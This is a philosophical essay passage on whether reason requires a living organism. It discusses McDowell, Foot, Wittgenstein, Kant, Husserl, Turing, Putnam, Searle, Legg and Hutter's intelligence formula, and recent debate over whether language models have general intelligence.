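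Boyle argues that additive theories inherit two problems from Descartes's division between mind and body. He calls the first the Interaction Problem. Suppose a hiker sees a snake on the path. If her eyes only trigger an impulse to jump back, the impulse might cause her to believe there is a snake, but it is hard to see how it could give her a reason for that belief. The second is the Unity Problem. If a reasoning part of her supervises a frightened animal part, she ought to think "it is frightened", but she thinks "I am frightened".

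McDowell answers the first problem by arguing that human perception already involves concepts. In a 1999 lecture, published in Willaschek (2000), *Reason and Nature*, he argues that experience must be able to show that a belief is right or wrong, which a mere effect on the nerves can't do. But if the hiker sees that there is a snake on the path, what she sees is the same thing she would judge to be true, so it can justify her belief. McDowell thinks people acquire the necessary concepts by learning a language, and that these become a "second nature". He also wants to avoid treating reason as supernatural. The philosopher Maura Tumulty explains that he rejects "rampant platonism", the view that reason is alien to everything human, because it leaves no explanation of how people can be rational.

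Wanting may change in a similar way. A hungry dog wants food, while a hungry person may want to wait until a friend arrives, or may be fasting and glad of the hunger.

Optical illusions don't settle whether the additive theory is right. Two lines of equal length can look unequal even to someone who has measured them, which might seem to favour the theory by suggesting that an older system is unaffected by what the person knows. But McDowell distinguishes having an experience from judging that it is correct, so he can say that the lines still look unequal and the person declines to believe it.

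*Transformative Theories of Rationality* raises a more serious objection, which is that if animals without reason don't perceive in exactly the sense that humans do, they don't perceive at all. Some of them clearly do perceive, so the paper concludes that the transformative theory is false. McDowell would reply that humans have the same sensitivity to their surroundings in a special form. This seems a fair answer, since one ability can take different forms, as swimming and flying are both ways of moving. But chimpanzees that change their minds when they discover that their evidence was misleading don't fit easily on either side of a sharp line between rational and nonrational perception.

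Human infants raise a related problem, because they can see before they can talk. If learning a language transforms perception, it must do so gradually and by natural means. Boyle and Mylonaki prefer to say that a human being's capacities are never merely animal. On their view, even a baby's sight belongs to a creature whose nature is to become a reasoner.

Aristotle's comparison of the kinds of soul to geometrical figures provides a model for the transformative view. A diagonal divides a square into triangles, but a square isn't a triangle with a piece added. But *Human Rationality* (2021) questions whether Boyle's use of Aristotle is sound, and Aristotle's separable intellect is an obvious difficulty.

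On the additive picture, human reason is a module on top of an animal mind, so engineers might be able to make a reasoning machine by building the module without the animal. On the transformative picture, humans have no such module, so this argument fails. But the transformative picture is a theory of rational animals, and it leaves open whether anything else can be rational. Even if human reason can't be separated from the human animal, a machine might reach the same conclusions by a different process.

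### The wolf that can ask why

In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), McDowell used a story about wolves to illustrate what reason does to an animal's nature. Wolves hunt in packs, and a wolf without reason simply joins in. A wolf that acquired reason could step back from its impulse to hunt with the others and ask why it should. It might notice that it could let them do the work and then eat its share.

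Someone might tell this wolf that wolves need to cooperate. The wolf could agree and still ask why *it* should cooperate today, when the pack will catch the deer anyway. McDowell concludes that facts about what a species needs can't settle the question for a member that can ask it. The wolf needs a reason it can recognise as good in its own deliberation.

McDowell's story is awkward for anyone who thinks that reason belongs only to humans, because it makes sense to imagine a wolf having it. It is also slightly at odds with the transformative view. His wolf keeps its old impulses and uses its new reason to inspect them, but if reason transforms wanting, the wolf's urge to hunt would change too. He could answer that the story is about motives and isn't meant to explain how wolves might come to reason.

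### Foot on reasoning well as a human being

The English philosopher Philippa Foot was more willing to appeal to what a species needs. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that people judge any living thing by the life form of its kind. Cats have four legs, and this remains true when a cat loses one. The injured cat lacks something cats should have. The standard can also concern what an animal does for others. Levy (2009), in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*, reports that Foot saw a defect in a honeybee that doesn't dance to show the others where food is, and in a wolf that eats without helping to hunt, even if neither suffers for it.

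Foot judged human choices in the same way. She discussed the Russian anthropologist Nicholas Miklouho-Maclay, who had promised a Malay servant never to photograph him. Maclay badly wanted a picture and could have taken one secretly when the servant fell asleep, but he kept his promise. Foot thought he had a good reason to, because human beings depend on being able to trust each other's word. In her view, someone who ignores a promise whenever it is safe is reasoning badly about what to do.

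Many philosophers would say that Maclay might have been wrong to take the photograph but wouldn't have been irrational, provided he got what he wanted. Foot instead explained rationality in terms of goodness, rather than the reverse. *Foot's Natural Goodness and the Good of Nature* (2002) quotes her proposal that goodness sets "a necessary condition of practical rationality". Philosophy Experiments' *The Natural* traces this idea to her friend Warren Quinn, who argued that people can't deliberate about what to do without some conception of what is good.

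As Levy explains, Foot thought that human good, unlike the good of other animals, is not the same as self-maintenance and reproduction. She can therefore accept that someone who gives up their life to stay loyal to others may be reasoning well. This is hard to explain with a theory based on self-maintenance.

It is less clear how anyone can know what the human way of life requires. People have made promises for as long as we have records, but they have also fought wars. Settegast, reviewing John Hacker-Wright's collection *Philippa Foot on Goodness and Virtue*, notes that Foot's early critics read her talk of species as scientific biology and unsurprisingly found it inadequate. Michael Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, argues that observation is not the only way people know their own life form. He answers McDowell's wolf by arguing that humans are reasoners by their first, biological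 nature, so they understand the most important facts about how humans live when they deliberate. On this account, Maclay already understands what a promise is when he asks himself whether to keep it, without consulting a study of *Homo sapiens* to find that promises are useful.

Thompson's answer makes the standard less biological, but also less independent of reason. If people need reason to discover what their life form requires, they can't use the life form to check their reason from outside. Foot's account concerns reasoning about what to do, and gives no grounds for thinking that the validity of a proof depends on how humans live.

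The account implies that a program has no life form by which we can judge its choices. A program can choose badly by its owner's standards, but it can't fail to live as its kind should.

### What people say thinks

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, Foot said that her colleague Elizabeth Anscombe introduced her to Wittgenstein's philosophy. In section 281 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein writes that we can say only of a living human being, and what behaves like one, that it sees, hears or is conscious. In section 360 he considers the protest that a machine surely can't think, and denies that this is an empirical statement. He writes that we say something thinks only if it is a human being or is like one, though we also say it of dolls and spirits.

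Wittgenstein thought that a word like "pain" gets its meaning from its place in people's lives, where they cry out, limp and comfort each other. If someone said that a stone was in pain, nobody would know what to look for. The word "thinking" similarly gets its meaning from its place in lives where people hesitate, try things, are surprised and change their minds.

Wittgenstein's phrase about what is like a human being leaves room for thinking machines, though his remarks are sometimes taken to rule them out. Just before the second remark, he asks whether the human body is itself a machine, and says that it comes as close as possible to being one. His test is resemblance to a human being, above all in behaviour, and does not require cells. Resemblance comes in degrees. A chatbot can discuss a problem and withdraw a mistaken answer, but it has no face and cannot get up to check whether the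 door is locked.

### Ferraris and the Vatican

The Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris (2024) argues in *Intelligence as a human life form* that the human way of life sets the standard for intelligence. Many animals have sharper senses than people do, but nobody considers this proof of greater intelligence. Opening a box might count as intelligent behaviour in an animal, but we learn almost nothing about how intelligent a person is by watching them open one. Ferraris thinks broader definitions, which cover anything that uses information to make decisions, are too vague to be useful.

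He compares the "intelligence" of machines to the "leg" of a table, a word people borrowed because they had no better one. He thinks fearing that machines will seize power is the same mistake as worrying that the table might walk away. In his view, machines could be far more skilled than people, but only organisms have drives, fears and purposes of their own.

The comparison is useful, but it only partly supports him. A table leg can't walk, but it does hold up the table, as human legs hold up a body. Reasoning might be like walking or like bearing weight, and we can't tell which just from people's having borrowed the word.

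Ferraris also says the mind was no more made for knowledge than the nose was made to hold spectacles. He is right that nobody designed it for that purpose. But noses didn't evolve because they held up spectacles, whereas being able to tell where predators were probably helped animals leave more descendants. That kind of knowledge therefore looks more like a selected function than a by-product.

The Vatican reaches a similar conclusion about machines, but starts from an almost opposite view of the mind, as God's gift for taking in truth. *Antiqua et Nova* states that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". It argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person. It uses the word "rational" to cover loving, choosing and desiring as well as understanding, and holds that a person's intelligence develops through bodily experience, relationships and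 moral education. A device that works only with data can't have the experiences people learn from, such as an illness or a sunset.

If "reason" includes all of this, present machines clearly lack it. But people who ask whether a machine can reason usually mean something narrower, such as whether it can draw a conclusion because the evidence supports it. An accountant who has never loved anyone can still find the error in a set of accounts. The note shows that machines lack much of what makes human intelligence valuable, but it needs a further argument to show that they can't reason in this narrower sense.

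The Vatican also can't accept that reason always depends on a living organism, because it describes human intelligence as a reflection of the divine intelligence that created the world, and God is not an organism. Its claim that a body is needed applies only to human beings, whose spirit doesn't exercise its "normal mode of knowledge" without one.

### Would Martians count?

Suppose creatures from Mars arrive and find a mistake in one of our proofs. They hatch from eggs by the thousand, never meet their parents and have no word for friendship. If reason is part of a specifically human way of living, these creatures don't have reason, which is very hard to believe, especially once we have checked the proof and found that they are right.

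Foot's approach gives a better answer about the Martians than Ferraris's does. The Martians have a life form of their own, and what counts as a good reason for action may differ for creatures with no helpless young to care for, but their proofs would still have to meet the same standard as ours. Ferraris could say that the Martians are intelligent only by analogy with us, as he says of foxes, but that claim is mostly about which creatures the word "intelligent" properly applies to.

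If Martians count as reasoners, though, the claim becomes that reason must be part of *some* living creature's way of life. Its defenders then have to explain what the Martians have that a machine lacks. It can't be human upbringing, love or language. They could point to the Martians' needs, but that takes them back to the argument from metabolism. Or they could point to how the Martians act and respond to correction, but a machine might do the same.

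### Usage or necessity?

If the claim is only about how people use words, it may stop being true as usage changes. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations for a living. Now it almost always means a machine, and people use the word literally. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

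Applying a word to machines doesn't prove that they have the capacity it used to name, because its meaning may have changed. A disk that stores wedding photographs doesn't remember the wedding, even though people say that computers have memory. The word "computer" is different, because the machine does the same sums as the clerks who once had that name. So it matters whether people who call a machine's work "reasoning" hold it to the standards they apply to each other, such as whether the conclusion follows and whether the reasoner would drop it if the evidence changed.

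Dumouchel (2019), in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, describes differences between human and artificial intelligence. A person is always in one place, and knows where a chair is as someone who may want to sit on it or avoid walking into it. Many artificial systems have no single location and no such interest in what they detect. Dumouchel argues that these differences partly reflect what people have wanted from machines, and he considers it an open question whether future machines could have an intelligence closer to ours.

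## The case that reason can exist without an organism

Opponents of the dependence claim start from reasoning itself, whereas its defenders start from living creatures and ask how their reasoning depends on being alive. The opponents have two independent arguments. The logical argument is that the standards of good reasoning hold for any thinker, whatever its species. The functional argument is that reasoning is something a system does, so anything that did the same thing would be reasoning, whatever it was made of.

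### Rational beings who are not human

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that moral laws, such as the command not to lie, hold for all rational beings and not only for humans. He thought that a principle drawn from the special features of human nature would be at best good advice for humans.

One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. Kant argued that the man cannot want everyone in difficulty to do the same, because nobody would then believe such promises and his own would get him nothing. Foot argued that breaking a promise is wrong because humans need to trust each other's word. Kant's explanation would also apply to the Martians who hatch from eggs and need nobody, if they made promises.

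Kant took the possibility of such beings seriously. In a 1755 book he speculated that the inhabitants of Jupiter and Saturn had bodies of finer matter than ours and quicker minds. He later wrote that we cannot tell whether other thinking beings perceive things in space and time, as we do. So he allowed that some of the forms Lorenz traced to evolution might be peculiar to humans, but he did not think this of reason.

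This shows that "rational being" does not mean "human being", but not that a rational being could do without a body. Kant would probably not have welcomed a reasoning machine. He thought that a rational being must regard itself as the author of its judgements. If people were free only in the sense that their own thoughts caused their actions, he wrote, they would have the freedom of a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once wound up. This is an objection to mechanism, whether or not the mechanism is alive, so anyone who thinks that brains also obey physical laws can't use it against computers alone.

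### Laws of logic and habits of thought

Many nineteenth-century philosophers treated logic as a branch of psychology, a view now called psychologism. John Stuart Mill thought people learn the law of contradiction from experience, partly by noticing that belief and disbelief exclude each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill's *Logic* of 1843 inspired much of this work but also contained important ideas that opponents of psychologism used.

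The best-known opponents were the Germans Gottlob Frege and Edmund Husserl. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both distinguished laws about how people actually think from laws about how they should think. With Wason's cards, for example, it may be a law of human psychology that most people choose E and 2, but E and 7 is still the right answer. Frege imagined meeting creatures whose laws of thought contradicted ours. He said that we would have discovered a new kind of madness, whereas a psychologist could only record that they thought differently.

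Husserl argued in 1900 that the laws of logic do not resemble laws about minds. Psychological laws have exceptions, and people in a delirium may well believe two contradictory things at once, but nobody would take this as evidence against the law of contradiction. Similarly, if all whales are mammals and all mammals breathe air, then all whales breathe air. This would follow even if nobody had ever thought about whales.

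Husserl then attacked the idea that truth is relative to a species. On this view, a statement is true for a species if the constitution of its members makes them accept it, so 2 + 2 = 4 could be true for humans and false for Martians. Husserl replied that no statement can be both true and false, because of what "true" and "false" mean. If the Martians use these words in our sense, the same holds for their statements. If they use them in another sense, as they might use "tree" to mean a statement, they are not disagreeing with us.

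A relativist could answer that "true for humans" and "true for Martians" are different properties, so a statement can have one and lack the other without contradiction. Husserl would call this an abuse of the word "true", but that is the point in dispute, so this part of his argument may beg the question.

Another part of the argument is harder to answer. If the Martians' constitution made them all believe that there are no Martians, then it would be true for Martians that there are no Martians. But a relativist can reach this conclusion only by relying on the fact that Martians exist and have this constitution, and that fact has to be simply true. If it were only true for humans, the relativist would have to explain it by the human constitution, and would then need a fact about humans that was simply true. Husserl also pointed out that if all truth came from the human constitution, nothing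 would have been true before there were humans, not even that there were no humans.

So an evolved constitution can explain why a creature believes something, but it can't make the belief true. This counts against Cooper's attempt to derive logic from evolution, but not against the claim that human reason evolved, since natural selection may have made people good at following logical laws that it did not create.

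It also does not refute the dependence claim, because the validity of an inference does not determine who or what can infer. Arithmetic applies to pebbles, for example, but pebbles can't add. Husserl distinguished the content of a judgement, which has no date, from the act of judging, which is an event with causes. Someone can accept his account of content and still hold that only an organism can judge.

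Husserl did not want to extend the act to machines. He wrote that a calculating machine understands neither itself nor what its results mean. Its results agree with arithmetic, but an engineer would explain its movements by mechanics. But he added that human thinking might work in much the same way, except that people can recognise by insight that their thinking was correct. The logical argument therefore removes one ground for tying reason to the human species, the belief that the standards of reason are human. It does not settle what a thing needs to meet those standards by reasoning.

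### Turing's game and Putnam's octopus

The functional argument is based on what a system does. In 1950 the English mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes a judge who exchanges text messages with an unseen human and an unseen machine, then tries to decide which is the human. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart.

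Turing chose typed messages because they separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he didn't want to penalise it for its appearance. He also warned against attaching much importance to the fact that nerves and computers both use electricity. The general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s would have used metal wheels, but with enough time and memory it could have carried out any calculation that an electronic computer can.

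Deery thinks that an artificial system would need some equivalent of an evolutionary history, and Turing had already proposed one. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it. The machine's structure would correspond to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing hoped that this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who saw a weakness could look for a change that might fix it.

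Machines can now pass Turing's test. Erika Johnson reports for the University of California San Diego that judges in a study there, announced in March 2025, took the language model GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. Turing had predicted only that by about 2000 an average judge would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

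The American philosopher Ned Block showed why passing the Turing test might not be enough to establish that a machine reasons. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could type at each point in a conversation, and looks the reply up. Nobody could build it, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible strings of 100 words, while the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But the machine would pass the test, and hardly anyone would say that it had worked anything out. This suggests that whether something reasons depends partly on what happens inside it.

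Functionalists can accept this, because their view is about inner organisation as well as behaviour. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the classic statement of functionalism in the 1960s. Some philosophers had proposed that pain is a certain physical and chemical state of the brain. Putnam objected that an octopus can presumably feel pain, although its nervous system is very different from ours. If an octopus could be hungry without being in the brain state that goes with hunger in humans, then hunger could not be that brain state. He concluded that something is a mental state because of its role, meaning what causes it, how it affects other states and what it leads the creature to do. The same mental state could then occur in different materials, a possibility philosophers call multiple realizability.

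Someone who believes that it is raining, for example, is in a state that rain on the window tends to cause. That state, together with a wish to stay dry, makes them pick up an umbrella. If they also believe that rain cancels the picnic, it leads them to conclude that there will be no picnic. Nothing in this description requires neurons. Block's machine does not fit the description, because it has a stored reply about umbrellas and another about picnics, but no belief about the weather that leads to both.

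The octopus is weaker evidence for thinking machines than it may seem, because its neurons work by much the same chemistry as ours. It shows at most that different living nervous systems can support similar states, and Putnam needed imaginary cases to extend the argument to silicon. Still, his account seems to suit reasoning better than pain. Someone could easily doubt that a state with the right causes and effects would hurt, but would find it harder to say what was missing from a process that took account of the evidence, drew the conclusion it supported and gave that conclusion up when the evidence changed.

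Putnam himself abandoned functionalism in the 1980s. He had come to think that two creatures could share a belief even if their minds followed different programs, so a belief couldn't be a state of any particular program. His new view doesn't support the dependence claim, because it ties beliefs less closely to one kind of construction than functionalism did.

### A formula for intelligence

Putnam's account offers no way to compare an octopus with a chess program. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to provide one. They condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into a general ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", and expressed it as a formula:

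$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π is the agent whose intelligence we want to measure. Mathematically, it is a rule giving the probability of each possible action after any history of events.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
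- V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ is the instruction to multiply weight by reward for every environment and add up the results. The total, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

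Suppose there are only two environments. In one, adapted from an example of Legg and Hutter's, the agent has two buttons and earns a reward whenever it presses a different one from last time. The other is a game of chess, with a reward of 1 for winning. Real descriptions would be much longer, but say the button game takes 3 bits to describe and chess takes 10. The weights are then 1/8 and 1/1,024.

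A chess program that always wins, but keeps pressing the same button in the other game, scores 0 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A simple learner that loses at chess, but soon discovers that switching buttons earns rewards and collects 0.8 of the available reward, scores 0.8 × 1/8 + 0 × 1/1,024, or 0.1, which is about a hundred times higher. Legg and Hutter judge Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, the same way, because it was superb at one complex task but useless at very simple ones.

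They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but a person who answered 58 would not seem more intelligent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects using the principle to define intelligence.

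The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess might take 3 bits and the button game 10. The chess program would then score 0.125 and the learner less than 0.001. Legg and Hutter reply that the choice of language makes little difference among reasonable languages, but in 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that an unusual choice can overturn the rankings. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

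The formula is still useful as a definition of completely general intelligence. It applies to a person pressing buttons as well as to a program, and being alive does not raise the score. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. They are unsure how well humans would score by the formula, since much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from human senses. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has similar doubts about how general human intelligence is.

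Intelligence in this sense is not the same as reason, as another of Legg and Hutter's examples suggests. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" to the first twelve wins the note, so an intelligent player will say "yes" to the thirteenth. But the questioner plans to shoot anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that the intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the player knows, even when it fails.

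That is close to a description of reasoning well, but the formula measures it only by average success. Block's machine would score as highly as a thinker who made the same choices. Legg and Hutter accept this because they want to know how well a system works, even if it works by looking up answers in an impossibly large table. They can define intelligence that way, but a high score would then be only good evidence of reasoning, in any machine small enough to build, and not what makes something reasoning.

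The formula also doesn't explain where goals come from, since the environment supplies the rewards. Legg and Hutter admit that this is artificial, because in people the system that treats a burn as bad is internal. They suggest that a more accurate model would separate this system from both the agent and the environment. Jonas would say that the source of goals is the most important part, and that they have left it out.

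### Stephen Hawking and the missing body

Legg and Hutter were defining an ideal, but Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, that AI already has general intelligence. They define it informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires real competence in a broad range of fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, so a pocket calculator does not qualify.

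They assess machines as people assess each other, by gathering evidence from conversation and problem-solving. Johnson describes three levels of evidence. At the first, a system can hold an adequate conversation. At the second, it wins gold medals in olympiads and solves PhD-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few humans make. Chen and his colleagues placed the best language models at the second level in February 2026, and AI systems have since proved famous mathematical conjectures.

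Much of the article argues against supposed requirements for general intelligence. A machine needn't be infallible or able to do everything, since no human is, and it needn't work as a brain does. Chen and colleagues also argue that it doesn't need a body, and that people who insist on one apply a standard they would never apply elsewhere. People would call an alien intelligent if it had no body and talked to us by radio, and they would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking was almost completely paralysed and communicated through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reproduces the passage in which they conclude that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence".

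Will Conner objects in the comments there that Hawking was an embodied human being who acted on his own goals. His objection seems decisive. Hawking ate, breathed and felt pain, and he had walked and talked normally until he was about twenty. Hawking's case shows that an adult can reason brilliantly with very little movement. Jonas and Di Paolo never denied that, because what matters to them is that a body has to keep itself alive. A brain in a vat is living tissue too. Only the alien might not be an organism, and the dispute is over whether such a being could exist.

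Conner adds that defenders of embodiment willingly call some molluscs intelligent, so the charge of bias towards humans is unfair. Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out that if general intelligence is defined as doing almost everything human minds do, and some of that involves controlling a body, then it is odd to call someone biased towards humans for mentioning the body. Chen and colleagues could leave motor control out of the definition, but they would have to explain why it doesn't count as cognitive.

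Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, makes a better case against the need for a human kind of body. He accepts that human thinking relies on the body in many ways. For example, people judge where a sound comes from partly by comparing what reaches each ear, which depends on how far apart their ears are. But he distinguishes what enables a mind to think from what limits its thinking. A builder needs a wooden frame to put up a stone arch, but removes it once the arch can stand. Similarly, children may need fingers to learn to count, even though arithmetic is not about fingers.

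Wolfendale's favourite example is a theorem that the mathematician Stephen Smale proved in the 1950s. It implies that a sphere can turn inside out without creasing if its surface can pass through itself. No physical ball can do this, and at first nobody could picture how it would happen. Several mathematicians eventually worked it out, including Bernard Morin, who was blind. People with very different sensory experience can evidently think about the same abstract object, and Wolfendale sees no reason why humans, aliens and machines couldn't do so together.

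Wolfendale also separates three things a body does for a mind: it gives the mind a physical basis, connects it causally to its surroundings, and provides a practical grip on them, such as a pool player's feel for the tip of the cue. In humans one body does all three, but engineers might separate them, for example by having a brain in one place control an android in another. People who use prosthetic hands can come to experience them as their own, so the body someone feels from within need not be entirely biological.

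This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only flesh can provide a point of view, but it is less effective against the argument from metabolism. Someone with a prosthetic hand still has to eat, and Morin was as much an organism as his sighted colleagues. Still, Wolfendale's distinction raises a fair question for Jonas's followers. Metabolism enables human beings to reason, as it enables them to do everything else, but Jonas's followers need to show that reasoning would be impossible without it.

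### Does knowing the mechanism make a difference?

Other critics of Chen and colleagues think that the behaviour of language models is poor evidence, regardless of whether reason needs a body. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the comparison with people is unfair because we don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour and can explain it only by intelligence. We do know how language models produce theirs, because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, and he thinks this explains what they do without reference to understanding. In his view, anyone claiming that a machine is intelligent would have to show that its known mechanism cannot fully explain its behaviour.

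This standard is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the firing of neurons, that would not show that people had never been intelligent. Mechanics fully explains why the wheels of Husserl's calculating machine stop where they do, and the result is still a correct sum. Explaining how something happens does not rule out another account of what is happening. Vannacci could answer that humans are a special case because we get our idea of intelligence from them, but then we would have to stop calling Martians intelligent once we found out how they worked.

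The mechanism is also less well known than he suggests. Engineers know the training method and the arithmetic, but not what procedures a model has learned. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego researchers, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful." The fact that a model outputs one piece of text at a time does not show whether it has learned to check each step of a proof, just as watching someone write does not show how they think.

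The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a more careful version of the worry, also in the comments at Daily Nous. He argues that knowing where something came from is always relevant evidence. People can tell at a glance that the apples in a shop grew on a tree, unless they know that somebody has been making convincing fakes. He would more readily credit a silicon alien with intelligence than a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved, while engineers built the computer to produce outputs that seem intelligent. It is reasonable to treat evolution this way, as evidence of intelligence and not as a requirement for it. But such evidence counts for less once people can examine the thing directly, as a botanist can examine an apple under a microscope.

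Maudlin also uses the example of a look-up table like Block's. He thinks its impossible size doesn't matter, because the example is meant to show only that an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right outputs. He adds that language models are unintelligent systems much smaller than the universe, and that their outputs are generally good. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent. Block's machine clearly doesn't reason, because it stores every answer. A language model is far too small to store an answer to every possible question, so it has to compute most of them. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that the model isn't reasoning, though its computation might still be the wrong kind.

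### The Chinese room

In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser objects to how Chen and colleagues define intelligence. They call it the ability to do cognitive tasks, but he points out that "cognitive" often just means "requiring intelligence". He also thinks the definition is too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal, which would leave a miner unable to tell gold from pyrite. In the same way, he argues, their definition cannot distinguish intelligence from a good imitation. Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

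The complaint about definitions is fair. But Feser also claims we already know that AI only imitates intelligence, since its methods can produce nothing else. He compares AI to stage magic. However impressive a trick is, we know it isn't a miracle, because sleight of hand can't produce miracles. He relies on Searle for the corresponding claim about computers.

In his 1980 argument, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a locked room. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese writing. He uses a rulebook, written in English, to choose which symbols to send back, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his replies read like a native speaker's. The people outside think they are having a conversation, but the man understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer, like the man, handles symbols by their form (syntax), and that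 this is not enough for it to understand their meaning (semantics).

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either, and the understanding might belong to the man, the rulebook and the slips of paper together. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word. Other critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, so that its symbols would have some connection to the things they stood for. Searle replied that the camera would only give the man more symbols.

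These answers are not conclusive. A man who had memorised a rulebook big enough for any conversation would be very unlike anyone we know, and his sincere report that he understands no Chinese might not reflect everything going on in his head. The story shows that following rules for symbols doesn't guarantee understanding them, but it doesn't rule out understanding in something that works by such rules. Legg and Hutter respond more bluntly that if understanding makes no difference to performance, they don't need it, and if it does, their formula already measures it. That response is enough for engineers but won't satisfy anyone who wants to know whether a conclusion came from reasoning.

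Searle's other objection was that simulating a process is not the same as carrying it out, as with his examples of milk and fire. Functionalists accept those examples but reply that it depends on the process. A flight simulator does not transport anyone, but an autopilot making similar calculations can steer a real aeroplane. A computer that plays chess against a person really plays chess, even if it never touches a piece, because a chess move is defined by its effect on the game. If a step of reasoning is likewise defined by its relation to the premises and to what the system concludes next, then a machine that takes such steps is reasoning, not merely simulating it.

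Searle would say that people are still doing the essential part, because voltages in a computer stand for bishops or numbers only if someone interprets them that way. Functionalists answer that a state can get its meaning from its causes and effects. In a driverless car, one state of the computer normally arises when the traffic light is red, and it makes the car brake. That state is about the light in at least a minimal sense, even if no engineer ever looks at it. But a thermostat has a state that tracks temperature in the same way, and few people think thermostats believe anything. Most functionalists therefore require much more for belief, such as many connected states that can correct one another, but they have not agreed on how much is enough.

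Even if Searle and Feser are right about computers, they have not shown that a reasoner must be alive. Searle never claimed that it must, and apart from its requirement of step-by-step reasoning, Feser's definition of intelligence would fit one of Aquinas's angels better than a bacterium. Searle and Feser both require a reasoner to grasp meaning. To turn their objection into an argument for the dependence claim, someone would have to show that only an organism can do this.

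## Can a mind shaped by survival know more than survival requires?

People who disagree about whether machines can reason mostly agree that human reason evolved, but they differ on how much people can know with a faculty that evolved. Natural selection favoured people who found food, avoided predators and raised children, and nobody's survival depended on knowing what makes the sun shine or whether there are infinitely many primes. Bergson thought the intellect's origin left it unable to grasp life, and Lorenz thought it left our ideas of space and cause unreliable in atomic physics. If reason's origin limits it in this way, some of what people count as knowledge may only be habits that helped their ancestors survive.

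### Trusting reason because it evolved

Evolution might instead seem to justify trusting reason, since ancestors who reasoned badly tended to die young. The American philosopher Robert Nozick developed this idea in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). Like Lorenz, he reversed Kant's view and held that selection had fitted reason to the facts. If a fact stayed true for long enough, creatures that found it obvious would have had an advantage over those that had to work it out, and would have passed this trait on to their descendants.

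Nozick recognised that selection requires only beliefs that are true enough. Euclid's geometry seemed self-evident for two thousand years, but it is slightly wrong about the space around us if Einstein's theory of gravity is right. The error is far too small to matter over the distance someone can throw a spear. So on Nozick's account, if a principle seems obvious, that is some evidence for it but doesn't guarantee that it is exactly true.

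Nagel (1997), in *Evolutionary Naturalism and the Fear of Religion*, a chapter of his book *The Last Word*, accepts that Nozick's story may explain how people came to reason well, but denies that it can be their basis for trusting reason. Suppose a biologist argues that human reasoning is reliable because of either selection or luck, and that luck is far too improbable, so selection must be responsible. Her argument relies on elimination, so it couldn't reassure her if she doubted that elimination was a valid way to reason. She has to see for herself that the conclusion follows from the premises.

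This argument succeeds against anyone who wants evolution to be the foundation of reason. It doesn't show that the evolutionary explanation is false, or that checking a faculty by its own results is pointless. People learned how eyes work by looking at eyes, and they might have discovered that eyes respond mostly to random noise, which would have been a good reason to trust eyesight less. Reason could fail a similar test if the best theory of its origin implied that it was unreliable.

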